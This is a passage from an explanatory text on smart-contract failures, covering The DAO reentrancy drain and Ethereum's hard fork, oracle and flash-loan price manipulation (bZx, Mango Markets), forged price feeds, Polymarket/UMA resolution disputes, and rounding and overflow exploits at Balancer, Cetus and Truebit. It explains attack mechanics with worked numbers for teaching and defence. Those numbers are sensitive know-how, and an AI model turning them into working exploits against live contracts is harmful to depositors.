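|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| First call pays | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Second call, during the first payment | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Third call, during the second payment | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Carol's contract stops and all three calls finish | 0 | 70 | 30 |

This flaw is called reentrancy, because the caller enters the function again before an earlier call has finished. In the safe order, the second call finds a balance of 0 and pays nothing, so Carol gets only her 10 ether. A contributor to *Code is Cruel*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, described this order as an unwritten law of the field. If something goes wrong between the two steps, the system may destroy money, but it cannot create any. On Ethereum, the contract can avoid even that loss by cancelling the whole transaction when the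 payment fails.

The DAO's flaw was in *splitDAO*, a function that let a holder leave the fund. *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016) traces the steps. The function calculated the holder's share of the ether, moved it to a new fund, and paid the holder any reward due. It set the holder's balance to zero only after these steps. The attacker's contract responded to the reward payment by calling *splitDAO* again. Each call produced the same share, because the calculation used the unchanged balance and totals that the contract had stored for that split.

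Programmers had discussed the danger in public by 9 June. David Gerard's *The DAO* recounts that three days later Stephan Tual of Slock.it announced that no DAO funds were at risk. Slock.it had asked the designer of Solidity to review the code, and he had done so. Daian found that The DAO's creators had already corrected the same function in an update to their framework, but the contract holding the money still ran the old version. According to Gerard, nobody could change it without two weeks of consensus among the participants. Such a rule protects investors from a programmer who rewrites the contract overnight, but it also delayed the repair.

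### The drain and the 27-day wait

On 17 June 2016 the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether out of The DAO, a little under a third of the fund. Published dollar values differ mainly because the price of ether was falling. Gerard reports a drop from $21.50 to $15 per ether, which would make the ether taken worth about $78 million before the news and $55 million after it. Morris (2016), writing in *Fortune* the next day, gave a value of more than $60 million. Daian's figure of $150 million is the value of the whole fund.

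The attacker could not spend any of the ether yet. The DAO had no direct withdrawal, so holders could leave only by moving their money into a "child DAO", a new fund with the same code. Buterin (2016), Ethereum's co-founder, explained the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* that the ether was now in a child DAO and would have to stay there for about 27 days. That gave everyone else until 14 July to respond.

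The delay trapped honest investors as well. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), a post on the blog Hacking Distributed, whose author had joined the call for a moratorium, pointed out that each child DAO had the same flaw as its parent, so an attacker could follow investors into their new funds and drain those too. Volunteers therefore began moving ether out of The DAO before copycats could take it.

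### The letter and the failed freeze

A day after the drain, an open letter signed "The Attacker" appeared online (reproduced in full in *Ethereum*, a 2016 post to the nettime mailing list). The writer claimed to have studied the code, found a feature that rewarded splitting with extra ether, and "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether". The writer quoted The DAO's terms at length, called any fork a seizure of legitimate property, and threatened to sue anyone who took part. The letter also included a prediction that a fork would ruin confidence in smart contracts.

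Nobody has shown that the attacker wrote the letter. It carried a cryptographic signature, but CryptoCoinsNews reported that Buterin thought the signature looked "shady" because its first byte matched no standard encoding he knew. But the legal argument doesn't depend on who made it, since anyone could read the same terms.

Buterin's notice proposed a soft fork, a tighter set of network rules that a majority of miners can impose. Miners, Ethereum's validators at the time, competed to add blocks by using computing power. Under the new rule, they would reject any transaction that lowered the balance of The DAO or one of its children. No past transaction would change, but the attacker's ether would stay frozen while people decided what to do. CoinDesk's *Will Ethereum Fork?* reported that some developers hoped to recover the money without a hard fork, by turning the trick of following investors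 into child DAOs against the attacker.

Miners were to vote on the freeze by adjusting the limit on how much computation a block may contain, which is measured in units called gas (Szilágyi, 2016, *DAO Wars*). Those in favour would gradually lower the limit from 4.7 million to 4 million or less by block 1,800,000, about six days away. Doing nothing counted as a vote against. The freeze would initially apply to every child DAO, and the developers planned to exempt those of innocent investors later.

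Someone claiming to speak for the attacker told CryptoCoinsNews that a smart contract would soon share 1 million ether and 100 bitcoin among miners who opposed the freeze. The offer may have been a bluff. If it was serious, the attacker was offering miners a bribe of more than a quarter of the ether taken, years before researchers published tested designs for bribing Ethereum's validators.

The developers dropped the soft fork because it would have let people run computations without paying for them, as Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* on 28 June. Normally the sender pays a fee even if a transaction fails. Under the soft fork, miners had to run a transaction to find out whether it would take money out of a DAO. If it did, the transaction was invalid and the sender paid nothing. Anyone could therefore have kept miners busy with long, free calculations and crowded out legitimate users.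 Lange suggested that miners vote against the soft fork until somebody had a better solution.

### The hard fork and the vote

A hard fork could still return the money, but it needed much wider support than a soft fork, as Vice explained at the time. There was also little time left, because from 21 July, Tual told Motherboard, the attacker could split again and move the ether to addresses the fork did not cover.

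Wilcke set out the plan on 15 July in *To fork or not to fork* (2016). At block 1,920,000, updated software would move all the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs to a refund contract, where holders could exchange 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. The DAO's code did not provide for this transfer, and the transfer did not require the attacker's signature. Unlike a rollback, the fork would leave a month of everyone else's transactions in place.

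Wilcke wrote that there was no right decision and that the Ethereum Foundation, which funds the network's development, could not decide alone. He turned to Carbonvote, a website that weighted each vote by the ether the voter held. The result would determine whether Geth, the Foundation's software for running a computer on the Ethereum network, adopted the fork by default.

Holders of only 4.5 million of the 82 million ether voted, a turnout of about 5.5 percent, and 87 percent of the ether voted was in favour of the fork. A single address supplied about a quarter of the votes in favour, but without it the margin would still have been about 84 to 16. The low turnout is a more serious weakness, because holders had only a day's notice and those in favour held less than 5 percent of all ether. The vote did not force anyone to install the new software, but an operator who updated without choosing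 an option would end up on the side that won the vote.

The fork went ahead on 20 July, a day before Tual's deadline. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the fork moved about 12 million ether in an "irregular state change" and that roughly 85 percent of miners followed it. The 12 million included the ether the volunteers had moved to safety. By the time he wrote, the refund contract had returned about 4.5 million.

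Supporters of the fork wanted to give investors their money back and preserve trust in Ethereum. They could also point out that the attacker had not yet spent anything, so the fork would not hurt any innocent buyer. AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016), a post on a venture capitalist's blog, treated such forks as an inevitable part of running a blockchain. Opponents answered that if a network can undo one contract, it can undo any contract. Hacking Distributed expressed sympathy for both positions. Its author did not want a thief to end an exciting experiment, but could not see how smart contracts would be better than paper ones if people could reverse them.

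### The ledger that stayed

Some miners and users kept running the old rules, and their ledger became known as Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had held ether before the fork now had the same amount on both ledgers, as Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork*. He announced that the Foundation would put its resources into the forked ledger, which kept the name Ethereum. At first, a transaction signed for one ledger was often valid on the other, so a user who spent ether on one could lose the matching ether on the other.

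Ethereum Classic's *Declaration of Independence* gives the minority's reasons for rejecting the fork. It argues that the ledger is valuable because it is immutable, and that if people can change one balance, they can question every balance. It also argues that the fork broke fungibility, the principle that any unit of a currency is as good as any other, by treating the attacker's ether differently. The declaration concedes that rescuing the investors "felt right" at first glance, but questions who could decide right and wrong for a worldwide community with different laws and beliefs. It also objects to the process, accusing the Foundation of rushing both forks and of calling the vote unofficial until just before relying on it.

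The attacker kept the 3.6 million ether on the old ledger, Ethereum Classic. *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail* (Morris, 2016) reports that the attacker was able to sell some of it by early September. The volunteers also still held their rescued ether on that ledger. They tried to exchange 2.9 million of it on a trading platform, which froze most of the money, and later set up a refund contract on Ethereum Classic as well.

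### Bug, breach and interference

People who argued about the fork often treated three separate questions as one: whether the code had a bug, whether the attacker broke an agreement, and whether the fork broke Ethereum's promise not to interfere.

The DAO's code had a bug in the ordinary sense, even though there was no specification to compare it with. Hacking Distributed doubted that the event was a hack, because a bug is a departure from what a program is supposed to do, and The DAO had no specification that defined this. It added that the code had hardly any comments and that the attacker had simply read it better than its developers. But the function calculated each holder's proportional share of the fund, which would be pointless if a holder could collect that share thirty times. Daian's finding that the creators had already repaired the function is also good evidence that they never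 wanted repeated payments.

Grimmelmann (2019), in *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous*, goes further and argues that even a program's technical meaning depends on social agreement, because programmers and users have to agree on what the programming language means. He treats The DAO as the most famous example. Every computer on the network had computed the same result from the attacker's transactions in June 2016, but in July most operators stopped accepting that result for one contract.

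The published terms were probably not the whole agreement. Hinkes notes that The DAO never required anyone to accept them and that they were contradicted by its other statements, some of which implied that agreements existed. If the terms were the whole agreement, the attacker did not break it, because the code allowed every step. But if they never bound anybody, they cannot have given the attacker permission either, and a court would have had to apply the general law of property and fraud.

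Hinkes calls the aim of such terms "code deference", meaning that participants agree to accept whatever the code does and not to sue over it. He thinks ventures have good reasons to want this, since a lawsuit could freeze assets that thousands of outsiders rely on, and if nobody controls the code, a court's order may be impossible to carry out. But he concludes that without major legal reform, no clause or program can prevent a lawsuit, though a well-designed clause can make suing less attractive.

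Electronic data interchange, which Sklaroff compared with smart contracts, is an older precedent. Companies that used it signed paper agreements not to contest an order just because it was electronic, and Hinkes finds little evidence that courts overturned these waivers. But the waivers covered only how the companies made a contract, not losses from faulty code.

Two later funds, both Delaware companies, gave their code less authority than The DAO had. The LAO treats an action by its code as equivalent to a written decision by a majority of its members. MetaCartel Ventures has its members promise, as far as the law allows, not to sue, but it treats "exceptional" outcomes of the code as errors and sends them to an internal dispute procedure. A repeat of the 2016 exploit would presumably count as exceptional, so the members would already have an agreed procedure for dealing with it.

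The fork left the legal question open, because miners could move the money without deciding whether the attacker had broken any agreement. It also broke the promise that applications on Ethereum would "run exactly as programmed", without interference from third parties. Users of the main ledger were left with a weaker promise, that the code would stand unless most of the network's operators chose to override it. In 2016 overriding it took 33 days, a failed first attempt and a permanent split. The original promise still held on Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money. A contributor to *Code is Cruel* suggested stating the conditions for a hard fork in advance, which would at least have let investors know what they could rely on.

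The DAO shows that operators can override a contract and that a serious flaw can survive expert review and public warnings, but one case cannot show how often either happens. The DAO was also unusual in ways that favoured a rescue. It held about a seventh of all ether, so a large part of the community had a stake in the outcome. The code also prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for a month. Otherwise, the attacker could have sold it within hours, and a fork would have had to take it from innocent buyers or create new ether for the investors at the expense of everyone who held the currency.

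## Contracts that were fed false prices and disputed facts

The DAO lost its ether because of an error in its code, but a contract with error-free code can also lose everything if it acts on false information. A contract that relies on an oracle for outside facts acts on whatever the oracle reports, which programmers call the oracle problem. If the courier in the delivery escrow confirms the arrival of a parcel that never came, the contract pays the seller 100, as its specification requires, and an audit of the code would find nothing wrong.

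### Where a contract gets its facts

A lending contract can read a token's price from a trading pool on the same ledger. This removes the need for a reporter who could be bribed, but every trade in the pool changes the price.

The contract can instead accept reports from selected parties, such as the courier or companies that sign price messages with their keys. Traders cannot change these reports directly, but a dishonest reporter or someone who steals a reporter's key can send a false one.

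Other questions need judgement, such as whether two governments have reached an agreement. Some platforms let token holders, who can read the news and argue about the wording, vote on these questions. The contract's outcome then depends on who holds the tokens and what they want.

### A price read from a pool

Many trading pools, like the exchange in the frontrunning example, set prices by keeping the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars constant. This is called the constant product rule. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 tokens and $10,000. The product is 100 million, and the price, which is dollars divided by tokens, is $1. A trader then pays in $90,000. The pool now has $100,000, so it can keep only 1,000 tokens, and the trader receives the other 9,000. The price has risen to $100.

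A lending contract reads this price and advances half the value of any collateral. It values his 9,000 tokens at $900,000 and pays out $450,000, which he never repays.

| | Tokens in pool | Dollars in pool | Price | Trader's cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 | $1 | $0 |
| He buys 9,000 tokens | 1,000 | 100,000 | $100 | −$90,000 |
| He pledges them and borrows | 1,000 | 100,000 | $100 | +$360,000 |

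He gains $360,000 before fees, and the lender keeps tokens that were worth $9,000 that morning. Both contracts worked correctly. Someone buying a tiny amount from the pool would have paid about $100 per token. But nobody could have sold 9,000 tokens at that price, since selling them all back to the pool would have raised only $90,000.

The contract is safe only if moving the input costs more than the payment it releases. Here the trader spent $90,000 to obtain $450,000. A trader who raises the price by a factor of *k*² pays an average of *k* times the original price for each token. If the lender advances a fraction *L* of the tokens' value, the trader receives *Lk*² times the original price for each one and profits when *k* is greater than 1/*L*. If *L* is one half, the trader profits whenever the price rises more than fourfold.

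This condition doesn't depend on the size of the pool. Moving the price in a pool ten times as large takes ten times as much money, but the trader also ends up with ten times as many tokens to borrow against. A cap on total lending works better. If the lender never lent more than $10,000 against this token, the trader would have to spend at least $10,000 in the pool to borrow that much, so he would gain nothing.

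Even the cap fails if he pledges tokens he already owned, because he can sell the 9,000 back to the pool after borrowing and recover his $90,000. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (2026) defines the cost of an attack as the smallest loss, at the true market price, that an attacker must take to move the oracle by a given factor. In the example this loss is $81,000, because he pays $90,000 for tokens worth $9,000. If he can sell them back before anyone else trades, he loses only the fees.

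### Flash loans and the bZx attacks

The trader needs the $90,000 only briefly, so he can use a flash loan. In a single transaction, during which nobody else can trade, he borrows the $90,000, buys the tokens, pledges them, receives $450,000 and repays the flash loan.

*Flashot* (2021) reports that the lender Aave charged 0.09 percent at the time, or $81 on a $90,000 loan, and that the trading platform bZx charged nothing. A designer therefore cannot dismiss an attack just because it requires more capital than most people have.

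*Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) studied two attacks on bZx in February 2020, which were among the first to use flash loans. The first, on 15 February, made a profit of 1,193.69 ether, about $350,000. It relied on a distorted price and also on a bug, which *FlashSyn* (2022) identifies as a logic error in bZx's own code. The second attack, three days later, took about $638,000. *Flashot* classes it as oracle manipulation, and bZx itself supplied the flash loan that funded it.

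Qin and colleagues then treated the choice of amounts as an optimization problem and calculated that the same two attacks could have made $829,500 and $1.1 million, well above what the attackers took. By November 2020, attackers had taken $7.4 million from another platform, Value.DeFi. Researchers have since tested AI agents on price manipulation.

### The Mango Markets trade

A trader with enough capital doesn't need a flash loan. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg withdrew about $116 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, after putting in about $10 million. The fullest account is the *Complaint* (2023), which sets out the US Securities and Exchange Commission's allegations against him.

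He used perpetual futures, which are bets on a token's price with no expiry date. When the price rises, the buyer gains and the seller loses the same amount. On 11 October he put about 5 million USDC, a token worth about a dollar, into each of two anonymous accounts. One account then sold futures on 488 million MNGO, Mango's own token, to the other at 0.0382 USDC each. The position was worth about $19 million and covered nearly as many tokens as the 500 million in circulation. He had gained nothing so far because he was on both sides of the trade.

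Mango's oracle calculated the price of MNGO from three other exchanges. At about 6:26 that evening, New York time, he began buying MNGO, mainly on those exchanges, and bought more than 4.5 million tokens in about 20 minutes. Few people traded the token, so his purchases raised its price to as much as 0.91 on some exchanges. The orders the SEC lists for one exchange total just over a million tokens, for which he paid only about $75,000.

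When the price of the futures on Mango rose to 0.54, the account that had bought them showed a profit of about $245 million. The other account had lost the same amount but held only about $5 million, so most of the profit could only be paid from other users' deposits. He borrowed against it and withdrew the $116 million in 19 transactions. According to the SEC, users' assets on the platform came to only about $104 million, so the withdrawals left it in deficit. Once he stopped buying, MNGO fell to 0.031, below its starting price.

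The trade fails the safety condition by a wide margin. Even at the highest price, the 4.5 million tokens would have cost him about $4 million, and his losing account cost him another $5 million. Mango already took its price from several sources, but MNGO traded thinly on all of them, and he could buy on each. The oracle also reported real trades. Mango's mistake was to accept as collateral a position about a hundred times larger than his purchases, valued at the price those purchases had set.

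The next day a council of seven, which included Mango's creators, halted the platform. Some of its members negotiated a settlement with him and put it to the token holders. He would return part of the money, and they would give up their claims and not pursue a criminal investigation. Holders of 9.46 percent of the tokens voted in favour and 0.33 percent against. Two council members who had helped negotiate the settlement cast more than half of the votes in favour. He returned about $67 million and kept about $49 million.

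On 15 October Eisenberg said publicly that he had made "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". He conceded that the developers might not have foreseen all the consequences of their settings. The letter attributed to the DAO attacker had made a similar argument, but that attack relied on the contract repeating a payment by mistake, and Eisenberg's trade did not. US regulators disagreed with him. *Release Number 8647-23* from the CFTC, which oversees futures trading, called the trade "oracle manipulation". The courts had to decide whether it was also a crime.

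### False messages

On 3 December 2026 an attacker drained about 1,421 ether, worth $2.23 million, from Hydration, a DeFi platform built on the Polkadot network. According to White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, the attacker forged a price update from Wormhole, a system that carries messages between blockchains. Hydration's contracts then valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars and lent against it. White does not explain how the attacker forged the update. Whale Alert's *Polkadot DeFi exchange Hydration reports exploit that drained about 1,421 ETH* (2026) adds that the team paused the affected operations, froze the remaining affected funds, and offered a bounty for the return of the ether.

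A trader who distorts a price by buying has to pay more for each further rise, but someone who can forge a price message can report any price at no extra cost. The theft is then limited only by the amount in the contract.

A contract can accept a false price even when it checks for a valid signature. In July 2026 an attacker took $23.75 million in five and a half minutes from Ostium, a futures exchange, by opening a bet on bitcoin at $5,000 and closing it at $60,000 in the same transaction. Хакер's *Протокол Ostium потерял 23 миллиона долларов за 5 минут* (2026, in Russian) reports that the false prices passed the contract's check because an authorized address had signed them. Protos' *More oracle exploits as Ostium loses over $20M* gives a stolen signing key as the suspected cause. Хакер treats the method as unknown, but reports that 151 days before the attack somebody had updated the contract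 that verified prices, and that the new administrators' addresses included the attacker's.

Three security firms had carried out six audits of Ostium. One of the firms, Zellic, had warned in November 2025 that the service delivering the prices could be compromised. Ostium fixed the specific example in the audit but did not address the wider risk. Its bug bounty had also excluded the contract that the attacker later used, because Ostium trusted the parties who delivered prices. A rule rejecting any price far from the last one would probably have stopped the trade, since the reported price of bitcoin rose twelvefold within one transaction.

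An oracle's operators may also know about a flaw before its users do. Four days before the Ostium attack, Bonzo Finance lost $9 million through a flaw in an oracle supplied by Supra. Protos reports that Supra had already repaired the same oracle on 11 other blockchains.

### Facts that people have to judge

On Polymarket, a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Anyone can propose an answer about whether the event happened by putting up a $750 bond (Boorghani, *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*). The answer stands unless someone challenges it. If a challenge leads to a dispute, holders of a token called UMA vote on the answer, with one vote per token.

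In March 2025, people had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the price of "yes" rose from 9 cents to $1 between 24 and 25 March, although the two governments had reached no official agreement. UMA's voters had settled the question as "yes".

Many users suspected a large UMA holder, and ForkLog repeated a claim that one holder had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, a quarter of all the votes. Boorghani's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* names an account with about 1.3 million tokens and notes that nobody seems to have made much money from the result. That is some evidence against a planned fraud, though a voter could have been careless or wanted to test the system. According to Cryptonewz (2025), Polymarket admitted that the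 market had closed too early but denied that this was a "market failure" calling for refunds. People who had correctly bet on "no" lost their money.

UMA's rules may give a quarter of the votes more influence than that share suggests. Voters who end up in the minority pay a penalty, which UMA says pushes them toward the correct answer. This works if voters expect each other to vote for the truth. But if a voter believes the answer is "no" and expects a large holder's votes to make "yes" win, the penalty gives her a reason to vote "yes" as well.

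Voters may also have money on the result. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis from 2026, republished as Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. Over a year, at least one voter had a stake in the bet in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. The ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. The foundation behind UMA told the *Journal* that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money.

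A voter known as Scout defended the conflict of interest. He said voters with nothing at stake spent "five minutes max" on a dispute, while people like him had a reason to do the research. He has a point about effort, but a trader who has bet on "yes" has a financial incentive to look for arguments for "yes", whatever the evidence shows.

Other disputes were more about what the question meant than about who voted. A Canadian trader bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire, and then Israel reached one with the Lebanese government. Voters with 87 percent of the tokens decided that this ceasefire covered Hezbollah. In June 2026, a $345 million market was stuck over whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

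Precise wording does not always help. One market was on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin in the last week of May but disclosed it on 1 June. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that the voters chose "no", although the question was about when the sale happened, not when it became public. Polymarket then added a note saying that later confirmation didn't count. In another market, the rules named a website to show whether a US government department had cut $3 billion of contracts. The website showed the cuts, but its figures were false, so the correct answer under the rules was different from what had actually happened.

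Polymarket says only 0.2 percent of its contracts lead to a UMA vote, which is good evidence that most questions are easy to settle. But there were more than 1,150 disputes in the first months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and the 0.2 percent is a share of contracts, not of the money in them. Agreements between AI agents could produce more disputes if they pay for work that somebody has to judge, because a condition like "pay when the report is accurate" is closer to the question about a permanent peace than to a question about who won an election.

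### Defences and what they cost

A lender can use the average price over a period instead of the latest one. In the earlier example, suppose the trader holds the price at $100 for 12 seconds, the time between two Ethereum blocks, and the price is $1 for the rest of a 30-minute window. The average is (12 × 100 + 1,788 × 1) / 1,800, or about $1.66, so the lender advances 83 cents for a token that cost the trader $10. A flash loan lasts only one transaction, so he can't use it to hold the price for longer. Other traders will also sell tokens into the pool at the inflated price, and he loses about $81,000 each time he pushes it back up. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) credits Angeris and Chitra with working out in 2020 when manipulating such averages becomes unprofitable, which depends on the depth of the pool and the cost of moving its price.

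The average also lags behind real price changes. If the token's market price falls from $1 to 40 cents, one minute later the 30-minute average is still 98 cents, and the lender advances 49 cents for a token that anyone can buy for 40. A shorter window reduces this risk but makes manipulation cheaper, and *ACon²* (2022) attributes the losses of the lender Inverse Finance to a short window. It also cites research showing that attackers can collude with miners to make even a long window cheaper to manipulate. *Ormer* (2024) proposes an estimate based on the median instead, and reports 49.3 percent less delay than a time average and a price error 15.3 percent smaller.

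A contract can also stop lending when the latest price is too far from the average. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) simulated a pool in which an attacker with 50 ether pushed the price of ether down by 55.56 percent. An oracle that reported the latest price passed on the manipulated price, while one with a 10 percent limit suspended its feed. But a genuine crash of more than 10 percent would also suspend the feed, probably when borrowers most needed it. In a pool with $10,000, about $490 of buying would raise the price by 10 percent, so a vandal could keep the lender closed quite cheaply.

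Limits on price changes can also produce false prices. The lending platform Aave let its recorded exchange rate for one token rise by no more than 3 percent every three days. According to Value The Markets' *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*, the recorded rate and its timestamp no longer matched, and the oracle reported a price below the market's. Borrowers with enough collateral appeared to have too little, and the system sold the collateral of 34 accounts.

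Taking the median of several sources protects against one bad report. If three sources report $1, $1 and $100, the mean is $34 but the median is still $1, and an attacker has to corrupt two of them to change it. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* finds that, among weighted medians, the one weighted by each pool's depth is the hardest to move, whatever the size of the distortion. Weighted means become more fragile for large distortions. When traders can freely exploit price differences between pools, the depth-weighted median loses its advantage and only the pools' total depth matters. Minor tokens therefore remain difficult to protect. *ACon²* notes that the operators of Chainlink, a network that reports prices to contracts, have little reason to cover them.

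Using several reporters also means trusting more organizations, or at least trusting that most of them won't collude. In October 2026 Polymarket announced new contracts that can take answers from UMA, Chainlink and other sources, and tentatively planned to use them for new markets from 2 November (The Block, *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral*, 2026). Six firms audited the code, and one of them also formally verified it. This work reduces the risk of another exploit like The DAO's, but it doesn't resolve disputes over facts, such as whether a ceasefire covers Hezbollah.

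A bond makes a reporter pay for a false answer, but like other fixed deposits, it deters less when the gain from cheating is large. Polymarket's $750 bond is tiny beside a $7 million market, so it mainly discourages frivolous proposals and leaves challengers and voters to stop serious attempts to cheat. A $7 million bond would deter more people from lying, but hardly anyone could afford to post it, even to propose an honest answer. Everyone also has to wait for the challenge period to end. In the delivery escrow, the courier would have to lock up more than 100 for each parcel, because a dishonest seller could offer up to 100 for a false confirmation. Someone would still have to decide whether the courier had lied before the contract could take the bond.

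## Later exploits, sorted by what failed

To turn a deal into a smart contract, people decide what they want, write it down as rules, and turn the rules into code. Usually they also give somebody keys or settings that control the code. A mistake at any of these steps can make the contract do something they didn't intend. A contract can also fail years after its launch, because attackers keep studying it after everyone else has stopped. The table sorts seven exploits by what went wrong.

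| What went wrong | Exploit | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| The code departed from its specification | Balancer, November 2025 | $128 million |
| | Cetus, May 2025 | $223 million |
| An old contract outlived the attention paid to it | Truebit, January 2026 | $26 million |
| The specification departed from what people meant | Beanstalk, April 2022 | $182 million |
| | Build Finance, February 2022 | $0.5 million |
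| The code was sound, but someone captured the authority over it | Drift, April 2026 | $285 million |
| | Kelp, April 2026 | $292 million |

Earlier cases can be sorted the same way. The DAO belongs with Balancer and Cetus because its code could pay a departing holder more than once, which its creators didn't intend. Mango Markets belongs with Beanstalk because the platform valued collateral as its rules specified.

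### Code that departs from its specification

Balancer is a DeFi exchange made up of many trading pools. On 3 November 2025 an attacker drained several pools that held tokens that trade at a nearly fixed rate. Contracts on Ethereum calculate in whole units and drop any fraction, which rarely matters because one ether is a billion billion units.

Suppose one unit of token B is worth 1.058 units of token A, so 17 units of B should cost 17.99 of A. A pool that cannot charge a fraction should round the price up to 18, so that the trader bears the error. Balancer's code in effect rounded it down to 17. This rounding would save the buyer less than one unit of A even on a purchase of 17 billion units of B, but on a purchase of 17 units that saving is 5.5 percent of the price. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, found repeated trades of 17 units at this rate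 in the attacker's transaction.

Ten purchases of 17 units of B cost the trader 170 units of A, but the 170 units of B he now holds are worth 179.86 of A. If he sells them back in one trade and the pool rounds his payment down to 179, he still gains 9 units of A.

Nine units of ether are worth almost nothing, so the attacker had to make the errors large compared with the pool. Balancer made this possible by letting a trader owe shares in a pool until the end of a batch of trades. Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 units and has issued 1,000,000 shares. The trader borrows 999,900 shares and exchanges them for 999,900 units, which leaves 100 units and, by the contract's count, 100 shares. He then makes many rounds of tiny trades. If each round lowers the value of a share by 5 percent, 65 rounds reduce it to 0.95⁶⁵, or about 3.6 percent, of its original value. He can then buy back the 999,900 shares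 for about 36,000 units, settle his debt, and keep about 964,000 units.

The real attack followed this pattern. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu counted 65 rounds in one transaction and put the total loss at $128.64 million, taken in under 30 minutes (*How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, 2025). Other firms' totals range from over $100 million to about $130 million. Balancer and others reportedly recovered about $45 million (BlockSec, *#3 Balancer V2 Incident*, 2026).

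Balancer's programmers knew that the code should round one side of a trade up and the other down. In a comment beside the faulty line, they wrote that it did not do this because they expected the effect to be minimal. According to Brener and colleagues, they also wrote in an early version of the comment that no error would arise unless someone overrode a related function. In September 2021 the programmers added a type of pool that did override it.

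Reviewers came close to finding the flaw. In October 2021 the security firm Trail of Bits reported the same rounding problem in a related type of pool, but could not determine whether it was exploitable and gave it "undetermined severity". Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) explains that the firm's 2022 review of the pools that later failed did not cover the shared mathematical code. Also in 2022, another security firm, Certora, used formal verification to prove correctly, among other things, that nobody could create shares without adding assets to the pool, but the proof did not cover rounding.

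Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) names two properties that would have exposed the flaw. Swapping one token for another and back should never leave a trader with more than he started with, and no operation should lower the value of a share. The code therefore met the specification that Certora checked in 2022 and violated the one in the programmers' comment. All three firms had worked for Balancer and have a reason to emphasize what was outside the scope of their work, but they agree about the cause. A perfect programmer would have rounded the other way, and the next version of Balancer did not have the flaw.

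Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, lost about $223 million on 22 May 2025 through a different arithmetic error, an overflow. A number overflows when it becomes too large for its storage space and loses its leading digits, as when a three-digit counter goes from 999 to 000. Depositors on Cetus chose the size of their position in a pool, and the contract calculated what they had to pay. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) explains that part of this calculation was safe only for numbers below 2¹⁹², but the check meant to stop larger numbers had a limit close to 2²⁵⁶. The attacker asked for a position so large that the price lost its leading digits and came out as a single unit of the token. The contract then let the attacker redeem the position for other people's deposits.

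The team had first added this check after the security firm OtterSec found a similar flaw in early 2023 in a version of the code for another blockchain, Aptos, and recommended an overflow check. When the team moved the code to Sui a few months later, it gave the check the wrong limit. OtterSec and a second firm, MoveBit, reviewed that version without noticing the error. *CetusProtocol* (Lee and Hwang, 2025), an audit report from a third firm, Zellic, lists only three informational findings from a review that ended six weeks before the attack. Dedaub suggests that the mathematical library may have been outside the scope of these audits.

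Blockworks' *Sui shares details on $220M Cetus exploit, vows to step up security* quotes Cetus as admitting that repeated audits "gave us a sense that we had done enough". Error-free code would have prevented this loss too, and a good programmer might have caught the error by testing the check with a number just above 2¹⁹².

### Old contracts that still hold money

Truebit's contract had been on Ethereum for almost five years when an attacker drained it on 8 January 2026. The contract sold a token called TRU at a price set by a formula and bought it back for ether. CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis* traces the loss to an overflow. The developers had used a version of Solidity older than 0.8.0, the first with built-in overflow checks. An enormous order made the price zero, so the attacker got about 240 million TRU for nothing and sold them to the contract. By repeating this, the attacker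 took 8,535 ether, worth $26.2 million according to Rekt's *Truebit*. A second attacker took another $224,000.

Truebit had never published the source code, and Rekt found no published audits. Verichains' *Truebit Hack Analysis* therefore reconstructed the program from the machine code on the ledger. Withholding the source made the flaw harder to find for volunteers who might have reported it, but it did not stop an attacker with $26 million to gain, because anyone can read the machine code. In 2021 a developer known as Banteg had called the pricing formula a "rug zone", slang for a likely swindle, but that remark did not identify the overflow.

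A perfect programmer would have prevented the Truebit loss in 2021. It is in a separate category because ordinary maintenance could also have prevented it at any time in the next five years. Someone could have published the code, paid for a review, or moved the ether to a contract with the newer checks.

Attackers also learn over time, while the code stays the same. Trail of Bits recalls that in 2021 few people in the industry saw rounding as a serious risk. Rounding flaws then emptied Hundred Finance in 2023 and caused one of the largest losses of 2024, at Sonne Finance, so by 2025 attackers knew to check for them. By then, Balancer's flaw had been in place for four years. A long record without an exploit is weaker evidence that a contract is safe if the attackers of those years were not looking for the flaw it has. DL News' *Truebit hit by $26m exploit as attackers increasingly target older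 DeFi protocols* reports that attacks on older contracts are increasing.

### Rules that depart from what people meant

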